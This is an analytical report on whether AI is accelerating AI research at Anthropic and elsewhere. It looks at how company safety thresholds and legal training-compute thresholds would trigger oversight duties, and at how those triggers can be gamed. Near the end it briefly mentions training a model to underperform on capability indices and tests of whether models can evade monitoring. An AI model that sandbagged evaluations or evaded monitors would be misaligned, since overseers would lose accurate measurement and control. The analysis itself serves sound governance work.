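*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI caused less than half of that acceleration. Tadepalli accepts METR's estimate of the pace but uses Greenblatt's equation to attribute the acceleration differently.

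Suppose AI triples effective labour. Researchers then have more ideas waiting to be tested, so each additional research chip is worth about 1.8 times (3^0.55) as much as before. If chips cost the same as before, a company that had the right number of chips should keep adding them until its research compute has also tripled. The pace of progress then triples, with labour accounting for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%, measured in logarithms so that the two shares add up. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, reports that applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% unexplained.

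Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. Anthropic may not have been able to add chips so freely, because it would have had to buy them or take them from training or paying customers, and each further chip could cost more than the last. According to Barlark, Tadepalli concedes this but calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of an extra unit of compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling. Slow decisions would also raise AI's share, but for it to reach 80%, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the ideal increase after a year. Tadepalli finds this implausible for a company that thinks about compute all the time.

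The limited indirect evidence partly supports Tadepalli. One researcher METR interviewed said that the only bottlenecks now were ideas and compute, not code. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to add research compute, but also suggests it had not added enough. Money was probably not the obstacle, since Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year.

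METR made its statements about compute three weeks before the objection, and they don't answer it. METR ruled out training compute, which is a separate pool, and expected no serious shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months. Neither statement covers how fast research compute grew. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway.

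A record of research compute over time would settle much of the dispute. Growth beyond the earlier trend would matter most, because ordinary growth already contributed to progress in the baseline period. In September, Anthropic proposed compute allocation as one of three measurements for tracking AI development, alongside the share of research done by AI and the oversight of agents. If companies regularly reported their compute allocation and separated experiments from final training runs, outsiders could check arguments like Tadepalli's without seeing the research itself.

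If Tadepalli is right, AI also needs to have helped researchers much less than Cotra thinks. With research compute unchanged, doubling AI progress takes an uplift of 5.3 on Greenblatt's figures. If compute rises in step with labour, an uplift of 2.5 is enough. This is also Kwa's central estimate, and it is much closer to the uplift implied by the code figures than to the 12 in the Slack polls.

### Two explanations from Google DeepMind

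In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

This is some evidence for nostalgebraist's account, since Google DeepMind, a second company with capable agents, had not accelerated. But it may have handed less of its research over to those agents.

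In an interview at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements could both be true, because Kavukcuoglu used the term loosely and a company can release models more often without its capability index rising any faster. The situation may also have changed within weeks. Still, the same company gave two different explanations for its progress in two months, and outsiders had no good way to test either, which is awkward for a regulator.

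### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

An intelligence explosion would require each improvement in AI to make the next one come sooner, so a doubled pace alone is not enough. In one of METR's *Notes* from July 2026, Whitfill and Cunningham discuss a paper that models whether this feedback could be strong enough. The basic condition is the one the first section expressed as *r*, the returns to research effort. Greenblatt's equation shows how much that condition depends on chips.

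Suppose agents do all the research, effective labour is proportional to the quality of the software, *S*, and ideas get harder to find, so that the same research effort produces a rate of progress proportional to *S*^(−β). With research compute fixed, the rate of progress is then proportional to *S*^(0.55 − β). As the software improves, progress speeds up if β is below 0.55 and slows down if β is above it. If the company can expand research compute in step with labour, the exponent becomes 1 − β, and progress speeds up for any β below 1.

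If β were 0.7, a made-up value, then with fixed compute *r* would be 0.55/0.7, or about 0.8, and every doubling of software quality would slow progress by about 10%. With compute that keeps up, *r* would be 1/0.7, or about 1.4, and every doubling would speed progress up by about 23%. So the same agents could set off runaway progress in a company that can keep adding chips, but not in one that can't. In practice, companies can't add chips at will. Kwa estimates that compute is growing about threefold a year, but an intelligence explosion would soon need faster growth.

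If research compute provided much of the acceleration, budgets and chip factory capacity will limit the feedback, and Tadepalli concludes that the finding favours rules restricting research compute. If AI labour provided nearly all of the acceleration, progress could keep speeding up with the chips companies already have.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which gives some support to the faster scenario. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

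The published trend can't confirm that, because METR fitted a straight line to the period after October 2025. A straight line means faster progress at a constant rate. Self-sustaining acceleration would bend it upwards, but one year of scores is probably too little to show a bend. Even a constant rate is not entirely reassuring, because if ideas are getting harder to find, as Cotra argues, uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace.

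### A trigger based on pace or on cause

A law could start a duty when AI progress at a company reaches some multiple of its earlier pace. It could also require that AI caused the increase, as Anthropic's own threshold does. The second version is closer to what people fear, because an acceleration caused by AI may feed on itself and one caused by a good year of hiring probably won't. But "caused by AI" has no single meaning when labour and compute multiply each other. In the example where both triple and the pace triples, AI's share of the gain depends on the question:

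| Question | AI's share |
|---|---|
| How much would AI have added if research compute had stayed the same? | 41% |
| What part of the gain comes from labour, measured in logarithms? | 55% |
| How much would the company lose without AI if it kept the extra chips? | 68% |
| How much would it lose if it had bought those chips only because of AI? | 100% |

All four answers use the same equation and facts. A statute could pick one of the questions, but a regulator would still need the company's private records and an agreed value for the exponents. The regulator would also have to rely mainly on the company's own account of why it bought chips, and the company would have a strong incentive to attribute its progress to them.

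The requirement can also let very fast progress go unregulated. Kwa considers a company whose AI alone has not quite doubled its pace of research, while its compute has grown eightfold in two years. Research would be about 5.1 times as fast, but a threshold that counts only AI's contribution would not quite have triggered. Whatever the cause of the speedup, external evaluators would have about a fifth as much time per unit of progress as before.

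The total pace is a better basis for a first duty, but it is hard to measure cleanly. A company free to choose its method could report anything from 1.1 to 2.9 on data like Anthropic's. The rule would have to fix the index, the baseline, the set of models and the assumption about difficulty in advance, and include unreleased models. Its threshold would also have to allow for error. Anthropic publicly said in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2, but according to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. A serious legal duty shouldn't depend on a difference that small. Crossing a lower threshold, perhaps 1.5, could require a company to report and open its records to an outside evaluator, whatever the cause of the faster pace. The evaluator would then investigate the cause, and the findings could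 affect what the company has to do next.

Models A and B would pass such a threshold on either count from the first section, whether internal (about 2.5 times the old pace) or based on releases (about 1.7 times). With a threshold of 2, only the internal count would trigger the duty. If the law also required that AI caused the increase, the company could point out that people chose the goal, that the agents' experiments used many chips, and perhaps that Model B had a larger training run than Model A.

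Even considering only the pace of progress, Model B is a single data point above the trend, as Mythos Preview was in the spring. If a rule required a second point to rule out a fluke, the company could use Model B for another search in the meantime. One point should be enough to trigger a duty that only requires a report, since a false alarm would do little harm.

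## Company thresholds for automated AI research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each include a governance trigger for automated AI research. The companies wrote these safety policies themselves and can change them. Anthropic's trigger has been tested the most so far. In November 2026 the company decided that it had met its threshold, about three months after saying publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

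### Tests of ability and tests of pace

Each company has one test of what AI can do and another of how fast AI is progressing. The table gives Anthropic's wording from July 2026, OpenAI's from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework in August 2026, so its column is provisional.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research scientist | Models could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |
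| Pace | Double the baseline | Critical: a new model generation in a fifth of the time, for several months | Substantially faster than the baseline |
| Baseline | The pace expected without AI's help, and the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much | 2024 | Historical rates |
| Who decides | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
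| Main duty | Planned safeguards and, in some cases, an outside review | High: tighter security. Critical: halt development until adequate safeguards exist | Tighter security and a written safety case |

A company progressing at three times its old pace would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Whether it met Google DeepMind's would depend on what that company's managers consider substantial. OpenAI requires the pace to last for several months, which prevents a single unusually successful model from triggering the threshold. But in three months at five times its old pace, OpenAI would make fifteen months' worth of ordinary progress before its duty begins.

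The duties differ even more than the numbers. Only OpenAI's Critical level requires a halt, and its test is the hardest to meet. Google DeepMind needs a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, before large-scale internal use as well as before release. Its duty could therefore apply to Model B during the ten weeks when no outsider can use it.

Each of the three companies decides for itself whether its threshold has been met, and none ties that decision to a single test score. OpenAI and Google DeepMind use automated tests as a first screen before investigating further. Anthropic gave up prespecified tests in October 2024 because fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger too early. It now weighs whatever evidence it has, which is sensible for something this hard to measure but gives outsiders little to check the decision against.

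### How Anthropic's threshold changed

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, had no threshold for AI research. The October 2024 version added one that a model could meet either by doing all the work of an entry-level researcher or by dramatically speeding up the growth of "effective" training compute, a measure that combines the computing power used with the efficiency of the training method. The second condition required the effective compute of the world's most capable model to grow as much in one year as it had in an average two years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated the average growth in that period at about 35-fold a year, so the condition required roughly thousandfold growth (35 × 35) in one year. In March 2025 the company turned the two conditions into separate thresholds, each with its own safeguards.

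In early versions of its RSP, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The thresholds were also getting harder to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but added that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

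Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do from what it thought the whole industry should do. Under the industry recommendations, a developer at the automated-research threshold should be able to argue convincingly that neither state-backed thieves nor its own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic treats this as a goal and doesn't promise to meet it alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development.

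The argument is reasonable, but the change meant that the threshold was no longer tied to any fixed safeguard. Instead of having to stop, a company that crossed it with inadequate protection mostly had to explain itself.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set the threshold at the point where a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could refer to either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified that it meant AI capabilities. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, which combine to a ninefold gain, and doubling that rate of progress gives an 81-fold gain in a year.

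Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the two readings differ widely. On Greenblatt's equation from the previous section, doubling researchers' productivity makes AI progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Anthropic's April staff survey reported a fourfold productivity gain, and anyone who took that figure at face value and thought the threshold referred to productivity would have concluded that the company was already well past it.

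The new text also replaced what a model "could" do with what Anthropic can "observe or expect", so a company could now meet the threshold based on a forecast.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, revised the threshold again. Until then, the threshold compared progress with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 added a second comparison, with the fastest pace the company had observed over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. Progress must be twice as fast as both to meet the threshold.

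Suppose a capability index used to rise by 10 points a year. Ideas have since become harder to find, so the index would now rise by only 5 points a year without AI, but AI keeps it at 10. AI has doubled the pace, which could cross the threshold under the April wording. It doesn't cross the threshold under the July wording, because the index is not rising twice as fast as it used to. Anthropic explained that the threshold should capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect this. It also admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

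The reasoning holds, because I. J. Good's feedback loop is about speeding up. But Anthropic gave less explanation for another change in the same sentence. The April version required only that the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, while the July version required that this seem likely. Both edits made the threshold harder to meet, and they came a week before the date at which Anthropic's next risk report would assess its models.

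Neither version specifies whether "AI progress" means Anthropic's models or everybody's, and METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers. The pace required also depends on which earlier period counts as the fastest. If it is the period after April 2024, when the frontier sped up by 90%, doubling that pace means progressing 3.8 times as fast as before that date.

### What Anthropic must do once it meets the threshold

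For this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments and better internal attempts to break its own safeguards. It also plans to keep complete logs of critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble. It will publish risk reports on the state of these measures.

Much of the work began before the threshold. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it met, about three months early, its goal of beating the outsiders it pays to find ways around its safeguards. Doing the work early is good for safety, but it means crossing the threshold changes less than one might expect.

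The clearest new duty is an external review, which Anthropic must commission if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that readers couldn't judge the conclusions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, must approve the choice. The reviewer sees a nearly complete report and has 30 days to comment publicly.

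Anthropic also promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that the models' risks are contained, and it has not yet matched them. Neither promise covers a close race with careless competitors, which is the situation people worry about most.

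The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve each risk report and decide whether its assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the trust. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors impose the same risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve it. This check covers the justification for continuing, but not the judgement of whether AI progress has doubled.

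### The February report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR considered flawed. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A company's research could therefore be approaching a dangerous pace even if the company has shown that its models cannot replace its researchers.

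METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated an important field. The tests are the better reason, because the public might hear late or never that a model had automated AI research inside the company that built it.

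METR recommended running a larger survey with more detailed answer options and gathering other evidence that would give earlier warning. Such leading indicators were important in the next report.

### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) applied the revised threshold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company reported publicly that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. According to Brinsa, its central estimate of the speedup was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

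Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The figure of 1.97 is what one leading indicator implied, not METR's own estimate of the acceleration.

Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with 1.97, but it left readers with the wrong impression because it omitted the useful information that the company could not tell which side of the threshold it was on.

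The policy's wording may have encouraged this. Anthropic has to "observe or expect" the doubling, so a merely plausible doubling doesn't count, though it need only be plausible that automation is a substantial cause. METR's November review, by contrast, called it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold. METR and Anthropic disagreed more about how to report an uncertain result than about the facts.

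Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust could have requested an external review of the August report but did not. METR reviewed the relevant part anyway during its longer investigation of Anthropic's pace and published the result on 5 November, when the models in question were at least sixteen weeks old.

Shortly before 6 November, Anthropic warned investors in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra read METR's findings alongside the July policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, stated with some uncertainty that this model had not met it. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company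 based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Zinner thinks both documents can be right, since one describes a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. This is fair, but it exposes a gap in the policy. The duty to commission an external review applies only if there is a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses the threshold. If the company as a whole has met the threshold but no existing model has, the policy, read literally, does not yet require the review.

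The word "expect" had been in the policy since April, so Anthropic could have reached the same finding in August if it had foreseen the same growth. It may not have foreseen that growth. Mowshowitz notes that a system card from about six weeks before METR's report put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, which suggests that the company's view was still changing.

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news summary, reports, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy. The company also delayed its next large training run at the end of November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents this delay as voluntary.

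### When the threshold lies inside the measurement error

METR's main estimate of the acceleration was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and nothing else is known about the true value, the chance that it exceeds 2 depends on where the curve is centred. The chance is about 37% if the centre is METR's estimate, 46% if it is 1.97, and 56% if it is the middle of the interval. None of these probabilities is high or low enough to say confidently whether the acceleration exceeds 2, and they don't account for uncertainty from the choice of method.

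In this situation, the burden of proof decides whether the duty starts. If the duty starts only when a company is 95% sure that its pace has doubled, the estimate has to reach about 2.6. If the duty starts unless the company is 95% sure that its pace has *not* doubled, an estimate of 1.54 is enough. If a policy sets the threshold at "double" without specifying the burden of proof, two honest companies with the same data and an estimate between those numbers could act in opposite ways.

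More careful measurement would narrow the range, but METR's investigation already took eleven weeks, longer than the agents' whole search in the invented case.

### False alarms and misses

Since some error is unavoidable, a drafter has to choose which kind to prefer. Let *p* be the probability that the company has really crossed the threshold, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Acting costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average and waiting costs *pM*, so acting is better when

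*p* / (1 − *p*) > *F* / *M*

At a probability of 40%, the left side is about 0.67, so waiting makes sense only if a false alarm is at least two thirds as bad as a miss.

A false alarm does little harm if it only triggers an external review, which takes some weeks of staff time and risks leaking a confidential detail. A company about to sell shares may also fear the headlines, which is a reason to let someone else make the decision. If a company fails to notice that it has crossed the threshold, its agents continue research under oversight designed for a slower process. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, its finding came nearly seventeen weeks late, long enough for two searches like the one in the invented case.

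An unnecessary review is also easier to correct than a missed one, because a company can drop the review when the next measurement comes in lower but can't go back and supervise research that has already shaped its next model.

A halt triggered by a false alarm would idle expensive staff and chips. It could also make a catastrophe more likely if careless competitors used the time to take the lead. Anthropic refuses to promise a unilateral halt for this reason. After repeated false alarms, people would also start to ignore new ones.

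The same threshold can therefore require different levels of evidence. With METR's margin of error, the company should act once the estimate reaches about 1.6 if a false alarm is a tenth as harmful as a miss, but wait until about 2.1 if it is twice as harmful. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows the relative harms well. Still, using them in August would have led to a review without anyone having to settle whether the estimate of 1.97 was really 2.

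### Model B and the choice of time window

If the training run took 13 weeks, Model B makes a year's progress in 21 weeks. Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years of ordinary progress within one year, so it has to decide which one-year period to measure.

| Period counted | Progress, in years at the old pace | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| The search and training run (21 weeks) | 1.0 | 2.5 times |
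| The year ending when Model B is finished | 1.6 | 1.6 times |
| The year ending when Model B is released | 1.4 | 1.4 times |
| The following year, if each cycle repeats the first | 2.5 | 2.5 times |

The second row adds the 31 ordinary weeks before the search, worth about 0.6 years of progress, to the year of progress in Model B. Over the full year, the company hasn't doubled its pace, even though it has just progressed at two and a half times the old rate. The annual figure is even lower by the time Model B goes on sale, because the ten weeks of internal use have produced no finished model.

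Only the forecast in the last row crosses Anthropic's threshold over a whole year. The company could expect the cycle to repeat, since Model B is a better researcher than Model A, or it could expect the easy improvements to have run out. The policy allows either forecast, and the people who make it would also face its consequences. The policy requires greater acceleration to seem likely, not merely possible, which would favour the second forecast.

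OpenAI's Critical test raises a similar problem. If the old pace matches that of 2024, the test allows a fifth of a year, or 10.4 weeks. The eight-week search alone fits within that limit, but the search and the training run together take twice the limit. Even if OpenAI counted only the search, one cycle would not show that the pace had lasted for several months. At Google DeepMind, managers would have to decide whether a single model amounts to a substantial acceleration.

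A company could avoid some of this by fixing two windows in advance. The first would cover a single cycle, from the start of the search to the finished model, and would trigger a review of Model B before wide internal use. The second would cover a full year and determine the more demanding duties.

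## Training-compute thresholds when AI improves the methods

METR needed eleven weeks to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, and people still dispute the answer. Legislators have mostly preferred to use the number of operations in a training run, which a company can calculate before the run starts.

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. The first uses the model's architecture. Training an ordinary neural network takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) it learns from. If Model B, from the invented case, has 200 billion parameters and learns from 50 trillion tokens, its training takes about 6 × 10^25 operations. The second method uses the hardware. About 19,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, reach the same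 total in thirteen weeks. A company that understated its parameter count would therefore also need chip invoices and electricity bills consistent with the lower figure.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York later adopted the same number. California's law, SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also lists criteria for a good definition of a frontier developer, and compute does well on them. Developers should be able to tell before training whether the definition covers them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result.

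### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025). California defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains. The act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

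| Law | Operations | Heaviest duties apply to |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year |

Both states add the compute used for later fine-tuning to that of the original training run, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by dividing one model's training into stages. California's text also names reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from scores on its attempts.

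Under a separate EU rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes this as an indicative test of whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. The test can miss a large change when training methods improve. If the original model took 5 × 10^25 operations, the limit is about 1.7 × 10^25. With methods six times as efficient as last year's, a company could use 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the limit, to do what would have taken 9 × 10^25 last year.

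The one-third rule never applies to the original provider. Whatever that company does to the model after the large pre-training run is part of the same model's life cycle, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Suppose a company trains Model A with 5 × 10^25 operations, then makes Model B by training Model A further with another 6 × 10^25. California adds the two and gets 1.1 × 10^26, so Model B is a frontier model there. In the EU, Model B is only a later stage of Model A. If the company instead trained Model B from scratch with 6 × 10^25 operations, it would not be a frontier model in California, but it would be a new model in the EU.

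### How a jump passes underneath

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute that a given ability requires. In image classification, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which cites that figure, put the efficiency gain for general-purpose AI at about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed models and benchmarks on a common scale and estimated a gain of about sixfold a year.

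The table shows how much compute it would take to match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today. The last row assumes that AI doubles the pace of progress, so each year brings two years' worth of sixfold gains (6 × 6 = 36).

| Efficiency gain per year | After one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
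| 36-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 8 months |

These rates are rough. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from changes to the models, which together amount to only about 1.9-fold a year. This estimate may be lower partly because their largest runs used 10^19 operations, and many innovations help more in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 operations and fourfold at 10^25. Estimates also depend on which models are compared, since later models will look unusually efficient if the first model to reach some level wasted a lot of compute.

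Even so, frontier models have already fallen below the American thresholds. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes post-training, and many of the models used considerably less. A reply to that post notes that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

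California's law covers any developer that "has trained" a frontier model, so one such model would be enough to keep Anthropic covered. But the law requires transparency reports only for each new frontier model. A Claude model could therefore advance the state of the art without requiring a report, if it did not legally count as a frontier model.

Model B, at 6 × 10^25 operations, also falls below California's threshold if the company trained it from scratch, although the European threshold covers it. Suppose Model A also took 6 × 10^25 operations, and the whole improvement came from the agents' new methods. In Anthropic's illustration of ordinary progress, compute and efficiency together grow ninefold a year. On that figure, the old methods would have needed 5.4 × 10^26 operations to reach Model B's level. California would cover that model but not the equally capable Model B. The agents'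 eight weeks of experiments don't count toward the threshold either, however many chips they used, because the law counts only the computing that went into the model itself.

### Lower thresholds and falling thresholds

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed cutting the threshold for large developers' models to a tenth of its current level, according to a Taiwanese news report, 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). By October, a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 was circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attributed the draft to Anthropic and warned that it would eventually cover far smaller startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

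Sacks is right that 10^25 operations are within a startup's reach. With the chips assumed above, such a run takes about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. But a revenue condition like California's would spare startups the most expensive duties. Sacks also argues, in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), that leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Kaplan's disclosure weakens this argument, because most of the year's Claude models used less than ten times the threshold.

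A lower threshold would cover Model B, but only for a while. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could match today's 10^26 models with less than 10^25 in about fifteen months. A company can also stay under the threshold by planning a run that stops just short of it, or by using distillation, training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. New York's original law covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The definition that replaced it matches California's, which doesn't mention distillation.

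Legislators could instead lower the threshold each year in line with measured gains in efficiency, so that it tracks a fixed level of ability. But a sixfold annual cut would lower it from 10^26 to 4.6 × 10^23 in three years. This is close to 10^23, the level at which the EU starts to treat a language model as general-purpose, so the rule would soon cover many developers with ordinary models.

An index also relies on gains that people outside the company can measure. The discoveries of Model A's agents stay private until Model B is on sale, and perhaps afterwards. A company that wanted a higher threshold could publish less about its methods. California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. A company could complete two search-and-training cycles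 like Model B's between reviews, so the definitions could fall out of date.

### Pre-training loss and capability indices

A trigger could measure how well the trained model performs instead of how much compute went into it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers compare their models by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale. He suggests common limits that each company would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Better pre-training methods lower the loss even if the number of operations stays the same, so a loss threshold would register many of the gains that a compute threshold misses.

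Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's loss figures for thirteen models and found that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Measured capability did not accelerate nearly as much, and researchers disagree on why. A rule based on how fast loss falls could therefore impose a duty long before one based on how fast capability improves.

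The larger problem is reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training and does not change this measure. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. At Anthropic's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, that gap equals more than a year and a half of progress. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored twelve points lower. Small differences mean little because the scores come from different test configurations, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is not small.

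A company at its loss limit could therefore keep improving its model with more reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan worries that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment risks. Losses are also hard to compare between companies at present because each company measures loss on its own data. OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase, and a company that chose its own test could choose one on which its models improved slowly.

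An index that combines many benchmarks, like the one METR used at Anthropic, covers gains from every stage of training. Model B's gains would raise its score whether the agents had improved the data, the architecture or the reinforcement learning. However, nobody can calculate the score until there is a model to test, and California prefers a test that developers can apply before training. A company could also keep its score down by testing with a small reasoning budget, omitting the benchmarks on which its model does best, or training the model to underperform.

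Anthropic's proposal would combine tests of the finished model, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to developing new systems. This combination is harder to game than a single number, but it is also harder to write into a statute because someone has to decide what happens when the measures give conflicting results.

### Rules attached to the company

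If agents can produce a jump in any model's capabilities by any method, it may be better to regulate the developer than the model. New York's original law came close to this by covering developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute, though only if they had also trained a frontier model. The amended law replaced the spending test with the $500 million revenue condition (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

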